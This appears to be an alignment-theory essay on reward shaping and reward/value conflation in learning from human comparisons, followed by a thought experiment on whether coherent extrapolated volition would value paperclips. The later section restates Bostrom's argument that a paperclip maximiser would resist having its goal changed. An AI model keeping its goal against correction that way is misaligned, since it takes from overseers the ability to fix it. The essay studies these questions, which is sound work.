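Ng, Harada and Russell's solution was to give every state a number, F, and to add the following to the reward for each step:

extra reward = γ × F(next state) − F(state)

The discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, so a γ of 1 means that delay makes no difference. If γ is 1 and F rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward adds a bonus of 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

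The extra rewards cancel along any route, because the learner receives F on arriving in a state and gives it back on leaving. If F is zero wherever events end, they add up to minus the F of the starting state. That total is the same for every plan, so the best plan does not change.

Suppose Alice gets a reward of −1 for eating vegetables and 4 for becoming healthy afterwards. Ice cream gives her a reward of 2 and does nothing for her health. Vegetables give her a total of 3, so she chooses them. Now let γ be 1, and let F be 4 when she has just eaten vegetables and 0 otherwise. This adds 4 to the reward for eating vegetables and subtracts 4 from whatever comes next. The table compares the original Alice with one who has these shaped rewards and one who simply loves vegetables.

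| | Wants health | Shaped rewards | Loves vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating ice cream | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Eating vegetables | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Becoming healthy after vegetables | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Not becoming healthy after vegetables | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Total for vegetables if they work | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total for vegetables if they don't | −1 | −1 | 3 |

As long as vegetables keep Alice healthy, all three versions of her prefer them to ice cream by the same margin. Shaping has moved all the instrumental value of vegetables into the reward for eating them without changing her behaviour.

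If vegetables no longer had any benefit, the vegetable lover would keep eating them and the other two would switch to ice cream. Someone who extrapolated Alice's values but mistook her for the vegetable lover would therefore have her eat vegetables even after she learned that they did nothing for her. The removal test would reveal that mistake, but it can't distinguish the original Alice from the one with shaped rewards, because shaping preserves the best choice in every environment. The Alice with shaped rewards enjoys her vegetables as if she already had the benefit, and is disappointed if it doesn't come.

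Whether these two want different things depends on what we mean by an end. If an end is whatever makes one complete outcome better than another, they have the same ends and only enjoy them at different times. But if an end is whatever is rewarding at the moment, they have different ends, and no choice can reveal the difference. The first meaning seems more useful for extrapolation, because that is mainly about which outcomes a person would want to bring about.

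### How much choices leave open

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that a form of the converse also holds, which the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002. It covers people who usually choose the better option, and do so more reliably the better it is. If two such people have the same discount factor and the same beliefs about what leads to what, and make every choice with the same probability, their expected rewards can differ only by shaping. Choices therefore reveal a great deal, but not how much of an option's appeal is its own reward and how much comes from what follows, and more data of the same kind does not help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for a much wider class of environments, and adds that choices reveal nothing about the rewards of things that never happen.

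Economists often get a single answer by assuming they know the reward of one option in every situation, usually zero. After eating vegetables, Alice's only option is to become healthy, so this assumption would give becoming healthy a reward of zero. If ice cream also gets zero, the calculation gives vegetables a reward of 1. These numbers predict her choices perfectly as long as vegetables are healthy. They also make vegetables her end, but only because the assumption ruled out any other possibility.

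Observers rarely know a person's beliefs either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a reward learned from behaviour can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a commuter who never takes the train may dislike trains or may not have heard about the new station.

A person's ends can also change while someone is observing their behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the ambiguity can then recur at every moment, and proposes reducing it by assuming, among other things, that rewards seldom change. That assumption would fit Dewey's suit buyer poorly, because he came to care more about style as he shopped.

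### A slight error with the worst possible result

An assistant that cooked vegetables for the wrong reason would still serve Alice well as long as nothing changed. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that, in general, ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a different error, which can be disastrous even if the environment stays the same.

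They say that a learner conflates reward and value if what it takes for the person's reward is really a blend of the two:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. Multiplying the learned reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change which behaviour is best. The agent in the example acts forever, so its total reward could be infinite. The value of a state is therefore defined as the amount by which the rewards expected from that state onward exceed the long-run average.

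The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward, M. At each step, the agent can try to move or stay. If it tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with only a small probability, ε. It can stay there for any number of steps, and moving always takes it to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

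Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and then one step at each goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, which is the worst.

If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 and the terminal goal 19.8. The instrumental goal is unpleasant, but it is valuable because the terminal goal is only one step away. Blending these values into the reward has the following effect:

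| Degree of conflation (β) | Learned reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Learned reward per step for always moving | What the agent does | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | Moves | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Moves | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 | Stays | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Stays | −1 |

The agent's behaviour changes when β reaches about 0.06, or about 0.002 if M is 1,000 and ε is 1 in 1,000. Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent will end up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

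### Why shaping is harmless and conflation is not

Shaping and conflation both put instrumental value into the reward. Shaping adds a state's instrumental value when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the agent gains nothing by waiting there. Conflation adds it at every step the agent spends in the state and never subtracts it, just as the bicycle program kept its bonus when it turned round.

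Adding up the values of the train ticket, the ride and the concert counted the concert three times. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal repeats this mistake at every step, counting the same expected reward of 20 again without ever collecting it.

Mill's lover of money behaves similarly. He can keep his money for as long as he likes, but he would lose it by spending it. Unlike the agent, who has misread somebody else's ends, he may have acquired a new end of his own.

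### How a common method produces the error

Researchers often teach an AI system what people want by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour is better. The usual method assumes that people judge each clip only by the rewards within it. But people also think about what will happen next. Someone who watches two clips of a chess game may prefer the one in which the opponent loses a queen, even if they care only about winning.

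Marklund and colleagues' second theorem describes what the method learns from such people. Suppose two clips each show a single step from the same state. The starting state's reward is the same in both, so the person is comparing the values of the two states reached, but the method treats the difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, it learns a reward equal to the value plus a constant, which corresponds to β = 1. In the example, the learned reward for the instrumental goal would be 18.6 higher than for the common state, although the true reward is 1 lower.

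According to their third theorem, an agent that maximises this learned reward will stay at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The trip to the terminal goal is worth making only if M is greater than 1, so the method fails in almost every case where the person had reason to want the trip. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but even a mixture can cause this failure.

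Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The published version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), refers to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs. This fits the theory well, but it doesn't show how much of the learned reward was value.

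Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem applies only to the three-state example, and that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend. They expect similar problems wherever a rewarding state is hard to revisit and an unrewarding but valuable one is easy to stay in. The difficulty of revisiting the rewarding state matters a lot. If the agent could leave the common state half the time, with M still 20, β would have to exceed about 0.63 to change its behaviour. If it could always leave at once, even a β of 1 would do no harm. Many human ends, such as a good meal or a friend's company, are soon available again, so mistaking the means to them for ends may do much less harm.

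### Learning goals and beliefs separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) had already proposed a remedy in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Their method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus their own estimate of the value of its final state, and it learns the rewards and the estimates separately. The estimates may be wrong, because they reflect what the person believes will happen next.

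They prove that the learned reward ranks complete futures as the person would if some reward function represents the person's preferences among futures and the person compares clips by comparing the futures they imagine following them. They then tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls, while the other thought it could and would come out on the opposite side. The two people therefore made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

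This is consistent with the shaping theorem because the simulated people also compared clips that began in different states. Shaping changes each clip's total by an amount that depends on its starting state, and these changes cancel only if both clips start in the same state. A person making ordinary choices can't compare different starting states, because all the options begin from the state they are already in.

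The method learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the person's estimate of what followed then cancelled out. For Alice, this would mean comparing a month of vegetables with a month of ice cream, where both left her equally healthy. Her answer would depend only on her taste in food, so asking her this question is a way of applying the removal test.

Marklund and Van Roy note that their method relies on people being able to see, at least partly, whether a clip achieves their goals. The method also treats the person's beliefs as fixed. And the real Alice may not be able to set health aside. After years of eating vegetables for her health, she may still feel uneasy about a month of ice cream, even if the clip shows her perfectly well at the end.

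### Evidence from outside ordinary choices

A change in Alice's beliefs could reveal more than watching her eat any number of ordinary dinners. If she learned that vegetables did nothing for her health and switched to ice cream, the vegetables were probably a means to health. Outcome devaluation experiments test animals in a similar way by spoiling the food. The assistant would also have to know that Alice believed the news, just as researchers could learn little from people who still wanted the snack after the attempt to devalue it.

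A change in the environment can show whether Alice wants health or loves vegetables, without any bad news. Suppose the assistant finds an ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables. If Alice wants health, the new ice cream is worth 2 + 4 = 6 to her and vegetables are worth 3, so she will switch. If she loves vegetables, they are still worth 3 and the ice cream only 2, so she won't.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open. They suggest observing people in several environments, because most sources from a single environment leave similar things open. They also show why watching the person in a new environment is better than predicting from the old one. If rewards can depend on the state a step leads to, a reward learned in one environment may be completely wrong in another wherever the two work differently.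 For example, while vegetables always kept Alice healthy, the table's entry for eating them and not becoming healthy could have been any number.

If people choose wrongly more often when two options are nearly equal, an observer can use the frequency of their mistakes to infer how strongly they prefer one to the other. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order. To make this inference, the observer must know how the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the difference, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to fit the assumed pattern exactly.

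The assistant could also ask her. If she said "I can't stand vegetables, but my doctor insists", it would learn something it could not learn from years of watching her eat them. She could be wrong about her own tastes, as the online workers were when they predicted how much they would enjoy better-paid work, so it makes sense to compare her answer with what she does when something changes. If she says she hates vegetables and takes the healthy ice cream the first time she sees it, the assistant can be fairly confident in her answer. If she keeps eating vegetables, she may be acting from habit, doubting that the ice cream is healthy, or enjoying vegetables more than she realises. The assistant would then have to ask her about the ice cream.

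## Thought experiment: would extrapolated human values include paperclips?

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a very powerful AI would work out what everybody alive would want if they had reflected much further than anyone can, then act on whatever they agreed about. Paperclips are a good test of this proposal because almost nobody now wants them for their own sake, though there are several ways somebody might.

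### Whose wishes, and changed how

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to have box B, because he wanted a box only for what was inside. Giving him box A because he asked for it would not help him.

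In this example, Fred changes his means but not his end. CEV allows larger changes. Yudkowsky describes it as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had grown up further together. Knowing more would send Fred to box B. Thinking faster, which includes thinking better, would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. Both changes would mainly correct people's choice of means.

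People can lose a terminal value by becoming more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates no one. If he would be horrified by the killing once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky leaves the wish to kill Steve out of Fred's extrapolated volition. Growing up together also matters, because someone who reflected alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from someone who went on living among other people.

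*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes three main ways people would change in the extrapolation. They would have more true beliefs, consider more arguments, and know and control themselves better. The AI would start from everyone alive at the time. This excludes animals and the dead, but if people would want on reflection to protect animals or consult the dead, the extrapolation would already include those wishes. A reader objected that giving equal weight to everyone alive is only one of many defensible choices. One could also weight people by their present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived.

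### What "coherent" requires

People's extrapolated wishes may be unclear as well as opposed, and Yudkowsky measures this in three ways. Spread is how unpredictable a wish is, for instance if there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and it ranges from wishes they would readily agree with to wishes they would find incomprehensible.

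Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, their wishes have little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly disagrees. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require much more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same rule, a similar forecast about paperclips would probably be a good reason to protect existing paperclips, but a poor reason to make more.

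Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules before he finished the paper. He came to see them as features of one pleasant future that people might choose. The initial process is meant to find out what process people would prefer, and a rule requiring compromise from the start might be impossible to remove later.

Arbital uses paperclips to explain what should happen where people disagree. Nearly everyone might agree on reflection that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, and still disagree about the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own pizza. If someone incoherently prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, the AI could still help by letting them pick from all three at once, or just by making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

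A small group can prevail if it cares enough. According to Arbital, a minority of committed vegans would probably be able to protect animals, because few other people would gain much from hurting them. This relies on a model from Bostrom in which each group has limited influence and uses it on what it cares about most. But in a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to the version in which bargaining starts from a lottery to choose a dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the world they would create is 100 times as bad as a good world is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, so they would do better to give up the whole future in return for not suffering. Someone who only wants paperclips can't make such a threat, but a procedure for combining people's wishes has to deal with both kinds of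 minority.

### Five reasons to want a paperclip

Fred comes from a society without computers or offices. Yudkowsky says that Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, yet would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. This seems right, so people can have a firm wish about something they have never considered. The example doesn't settle whether they would want any paperclips at all.

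As stationery, the paperclip is like Fred's box. People would stop wanting paperclips if someone invented a better fastener, and knowing more could only change how useful they think paperclips are. After any amount of reflection, people could still want paperclips as long as they had paper to hold together, but only as a means. An AI trained only on office purchasing records might still mistake paperclips for an end. A few people could be exceptions, such as an engineer who admires the paperclip as a tool that does its job almost perfectly, much as Kagan's enthusiast admires a racing car.

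A collector is more likely to want paperclips for their own sake. Suppose Ruth owns 4,000 of them, sorted by maker and decade. She could sell the collection, and she enjoys showing it to other collectors. If she would keep it even with no buyers or visitors, her desire for it passes the removal test. But she may value collecting for its own sake, and paperclips only as something to collect. We could find out by offering her an equally fine collection of buttons in exchange. If she gladly accepted, paperclips would matter to her only as something to collect. If she refused, she would care about paperclips, or at least about the ones she owns.

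Reflection gives Ruth little reason to stop collecting paperclips. If she learned that one of her rarest specimens was a forgery, she would throw it out and keep the rest. If she remembered that her collecting began with a tin on her grandfather's desk, she would probably be pleased. The collection takes up a cupboard and some Saturdays. The most serious threat to the hobby is her own opinion of it. If she feels it as a compulsion and wishes she were free of it, the same change that removed Fred's hatred would probably remove her love of paperclips. Otherwise she would go on valuing them for their own sake, though hardly anyone else does.

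People can also value a paperclip as a symbol. In 1940, students in Nazi-occupied Norway wore paperclips on their lapels to show that they were bound together, partly as a means of encouraging one another. That purpose ended with the occupation, but a family might still treasure the paperclip that a grandmother wore, and a new one would not replace it. In 1998, pupils at a school in Whitwell, Tennessee, began collecting paperclips to represent people murdered in the Holocaust, and 11 million of them now fill a German railway wagon at the school. If somebody secretly exchanged them for identical new ones, the memorial would teach the same lesson, but many visitors would feel cheated when they found out.

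As with a wedding ring, these paperclips pass the removal test because of what they stand for. Their value also depends on certain beliefs. Someone who believes the popular legend that a Norwegian invented the paperclip can learn the truth and still honour the students who wore it. Learning that nobody had ever worn one would damage the attachment much more. Assuming the history is true, people could keep this attachment after any amount of reflection, but it would give them no reason to make paperclips in bulk, because the 11 million in the wagon match the number of dead and another billion would represent nobody.

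A reader commenting on the post *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* would rather have a universe full of paperclips than an empty one, because the paperclips would be a sign that humans had once existed. The preference is weak, and the reader would drop it if the alternative contained life somewhere between trilobites and early human ancestors. The reader also suspects that the preference may be confused, since no one would be there to see the sign. It need not be, because a person can want something to be true after their death without expecting to enjoy it. But the reader wants a monument to humanity, and any other durable trace of humanity would also satisfy that wish.

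Someone might like a paperclip just for its shape, a single piece of wire bent into neat loops. This pleasure does not depend on any belief about what the paperclip leads to, so more knowledge would not correct it. That makes it the easiest liking to keep on reflection. It also requires the least, since one paperclip is enough to look at and the thousandth adds almost nothing. If the person would not mind the paperclip vanishing when no one was looking, their end is the pleasure rather than the paperclip, and a good photograph might provide that pleasure too.

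Finally, a civilisation might make astronomical numbers of paperclips while wanting something else. Fusing light atomic nuclei releases energy, and so does splitting heavy ones, but iron nuclei are among the most tightly bound and yield no energy either way. A civilisation that used all the nuclear fuel it could reach would therefore leave a great deal of iron behind. With slightly more effort it could bend the iron into paperclips, and a distant observer might conclude that it valued paperclips for their own sake.

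In this case the civilisation wants the energy and the iron is waste, so the paperclips would not even be a means. If it could get more energy by dropping the iron into black holes, it would drop the paperclips in too. Anyone who wanted to keep them for their beauty would have the same reason as the admirer of the single paperclip, and could probably make something more beautiful from the same iron.

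Venkat Arun, a computer scientist, imagines the opposite case, in which paperclips are the purpose and everything else is a by-product. Machines built to make paperclips might form lasting partnerships and communities, and wonder whether lighter elements could be fused into iron. Arun compares them with humans, who developed friendship, science and music even though evolution favoured only reproduction. A reflective person could well value such a world, but they would value it for the friendships and the wonder, if the machines really had them, and would value it just as much if the machines made something other than paperclips.

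### Wanting some, and wanting as many as possible

None of these people is a paperclip maximiser, which LessWrong defines as an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. For such an agent, the billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first. Ruth would find a delivery of a million identical paperclips a nuisance, but a maximiser would value every one of them.

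The difference affects how a reflective person would divide their resources. Suppose they have one unit in total. They devote an amount a to everything else they care about, including stationery, and an amount p to paperclips for their own sake, so a + p = 1. Let w be how much weight they give to paperclips, and suppose that more of either thing matters less the more there already is:

U = √a + w√p

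At the best division, they could gain nothing by moving a little from one use to the other, so the two slopes are equal:

1 / (2√a) = w / (2√p)

This gives p = w²a. Since a + p = 1, the share for paperclips is

p = w² / (1 + w²)

With a w of 0.01, the person cares a hundredth as much about paperclips but gives them about a ten-thousandth of the resources. If value is instead proportional to resources, as it is for the maximiser, then U = a + wp, and the person gives paperclips nothing when w is below 1 and everything when it is above 1.

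Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee paperclips a share. With square-root utility, the first tiny amount spent on paperclips is extremely valuable for its size, so anyone who cares about paperclips at all will spend something on them. If U = ln(1 + a) + w ln(1 + p), the first tiny amount has limited value for its size, and the person spends nothing on paperclips unless w is above 0.5.

| Weight on paperclips (w) | Share with square roots | Share with logarithms | Share with proportional value |
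|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 42% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 55% | 57% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A small share can still be a huge amount. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so someone who controlled all of it and had the square-root values would devote 10 million stars to paperclips at a w of 0.01. Ruth would be appalled, because she only wants enough paperclips to fill her cupboard. A curve that rises until the cupboard is full and then stays flat would represent her better, and the share she spent on paperclips would shrink as she got richer.

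For humanity as a whole, the result depends on how an AI combines people's values. Suppose one person in a million has square-root values with a w of 0.01 and no one else cares about paperclips. If everyone receives an equal share of the world's resources and spends it as they like, that person spends a ten-thousandth of their share on paperclips, so one part in 10 billion of the world's resources goes to paperclips. If the AI averages everyone's values first, the average w is 0.00000001, and the paperclips' share is the square of that, which is a million times smaller than under the first method. Arbital's advice about pizza favours the first method, since that method lets people make their own choices where they disagree.

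Giving these human likings any plausible weight would not lead to a universe of paperclips. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes this point using the philosopher William Frankena's list of ends, which includes life, health, happiness and some thirty others. People may be wrong about what belongs on the list, but it is hard to see how they could be so wrong that the whole list should be replaced by "make as many paperclips as possible". Adding a very small entry for Ruth's cupboard would not make that any more likely.

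### What if an agent started with paperclips?

People who reflect from ordinary human values would not become paperclip maximisers, but this doesn't show that reflection itself counts against paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. An agent could excel at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its final goal.

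Such an agent would usually have a reason to keep its goal. If a paperclip maximiser changed itself to want something else, it would expect fewer paperclips to exist, so by its present standard the change would be a mistake. Bostrom describes some exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or already want to become more compassionate, or drop part of a complicated goal that took up a lot of storage and hardly ever mattered. He also says that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what these are. Ruth, unlike the maximiser, might discover by reflecting that she loves paperclips less than she thought.

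If Bostrom is right, paperclips have no large place in extrapolated human values, because almost no one begins with more than a slight liking for them and the changes that CEV allows would not normally strengthen it. Bostrom thinks that all human minds, even those of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, are very similar compared with the range of possible minds. It is therefore reasonable to expect nearly everyone to give the same answer about paperclip universes. Ruth can keep her collection because nothing else she wants conflicts with it, which is also why the maximiser keeps its goal.

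The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't imply that anyone will build this one. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer*, many people took the thought experiment to be about an AI instructed to manufacture paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Both versions end with the same agent, but in his version nobody chose the goal it ends up pursuing.

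Moral realists, who think there are facts about what is worth wanting, can object that Bostrom's idea of intelligence is too narrow. An agent clever enough to take over the world would have to understand mathematics and other things it could not see or touch. Some realists argue that it would come to understand value in the same way. It would realise that happiness is worth having and paperclips are not, just as a fully rational person would stop being indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. On this view, any person or machine that reflected enough would stop valuing paperclips, whatever values it started with.

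Bostrom replies that his thesis could be true even if there are moral facts and everyone who fully understood them would act on them, because an agent might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand those facts. Realists needn't disagree, because some of them hold that careful reasoning only makes a person's views more coherent, so someone who starts far from the truth may end up with views that are perfectly coherent but false. The dispute is mostly about whether being good at reasoning in general includes being able to recognise what is worthwhile. People's agreement that a universe of paperclips is worthless can't settle this, because both views predict it. Realists would expect people to agree because they can see that it is true, and Bostrom would expect them to agree because they start out so alike.

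Arbital tries to explain how people can be mistaken about what is right without assuming that an argument could persuade every possible mind. It compares "right" with "six". People can miscount six apples on a table, and a pill that made everyone see seven would not add an apple. On this account, what is right for a speaker is whatever would result from extrapolating that speaker's mind as it is now, so a pill that made people love paperclips would not make paperclips good. A paperclip maximiser can be correct about what is right in this sense and still act on something else, just as someone who doesn't care about apples can count them correctly.

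Ruth can be wrong about her collection on both the realist's account and Arbital's. A realist could tell her that her enjoyment is good but the paperclips themselves are worthless, whatever she would think after reflecting. On Arbital's account, she is wrong only if her extrapolated self would stop caring about them. For humanity as a whole, the two accounts have the same practical implications. Yudkowsky points out that if some argument would convince every open-minded human, CEV would find it, because the AI would extrapolate how people respond to arguments. He doubted that such an argument exists.

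### When other people's futures look like paperclips

Nearly everyone rejects a universe of paperclips, but this doesn't mean they would agree on a better one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect less agreement in the future than we see today. People with very different outlooks all want health, wealth and freedom, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, so their agreement may hide differences in what they ultimately value. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the first may want a life of undisturbed bliss, while the second may object that such a life leaves hardly any preferences to satisfy.

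Forethought also points out that people have done very little reflecting so far. Two walkers who start from the same place will still be close together after 10 metres, whatever their directions, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People may also agree now partly because of outside pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. These arguments don't show that people's values would diverge with more reflection, but they do make today's agreement weak evidence of what people would end up valuing.

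In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether people whose values diverged might come to see one another as paperclip maximisers. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so a future missing one element of it could lose nearly all its worth. His examples are a future without boredom, in which people repeat a single perfect experience for ever, and one in which they live in experience machines without contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with such futures. If reflection didn't change their minds, their ideal future would be worth little more than paperclips by Yudkowsky's standard.

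The worry grows when someone pursues a value as far as possible. Ordinary moral views agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, because they all had to fit the same familiar cases, but they diverge widely when taken to extremes. People who want to maximise happiness and people who want only to minimise suffering have much in common, but the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even those who wanted to fill it with bliss could disagree about which kind was best. Carlsmith follows this reasoning until each person trusts only themselves, and then only their present self, since a good book might change their values tomorrow.

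He does not accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips. The argument assumes that people's values differ after reflection, and that each person wants a future so exact that a slight difference ruins it. Either assumption can fail without the other. The second fails for Ruth, who wants a full cupboard and otherwise wishes her neighbours well, so she leaves nearly everything to them. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that if people with different values were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, and it doesn't seem to be.

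Two recent proposals try not to rely on agreement about ends. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at a world in which many people and institutions pursue different goals, without assuming that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since its only standard is what people would want. It proposes that AI systems keep to accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because achieving nearly any set of goals requires them. Ruth and her neighbours could agree on these means without sharing any ends, but that agreement wouldn't settle what to do with the galaxies, which is where Forethought expects the disagreement to begin.

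In a companion essay, Carlsmith extends the example of the eccentric collector to a community of kind, honest, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on making paperclips. They keep stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the richer ones own warehouses. He thinks their neighbours have no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors or fans of noise music. He believes caring about other people includes giving some weight to what they want, even when it seems pointless. On this view, a reflective person might help Ruth find a rare paperclip without wanting any themselves, and paperclips would have a small place in that person's values as a way of respecting hers.

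Carlsmith then supposes that the group works so hard and well that it fairly comes to own most of the universe. Everyone else is safe and has ample room for their own pursuits, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He would regard this as a "catastrophic waste of potential", though a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they own. He objects only to how much of the universe becomes paperclips, not to the wish to make them, and he would oppose the group's plans for the galaxies through fair competition rather than force.

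The group consists of humans, so CEV would include its members' wishes. Carlsmith argues that if AI systems with moral standing and unusual values were already living among us when the extrapolation began, CEV should probably also include their wishes. Excluding them because they aren't human would be prejudice, and excluding them because their values differ would justify excluding many humans too. If some of those systems peacefully wanted paperclips, paperclips would be among the things the extrapolated population valued for their own sake, even if every human in it remained indifferent.
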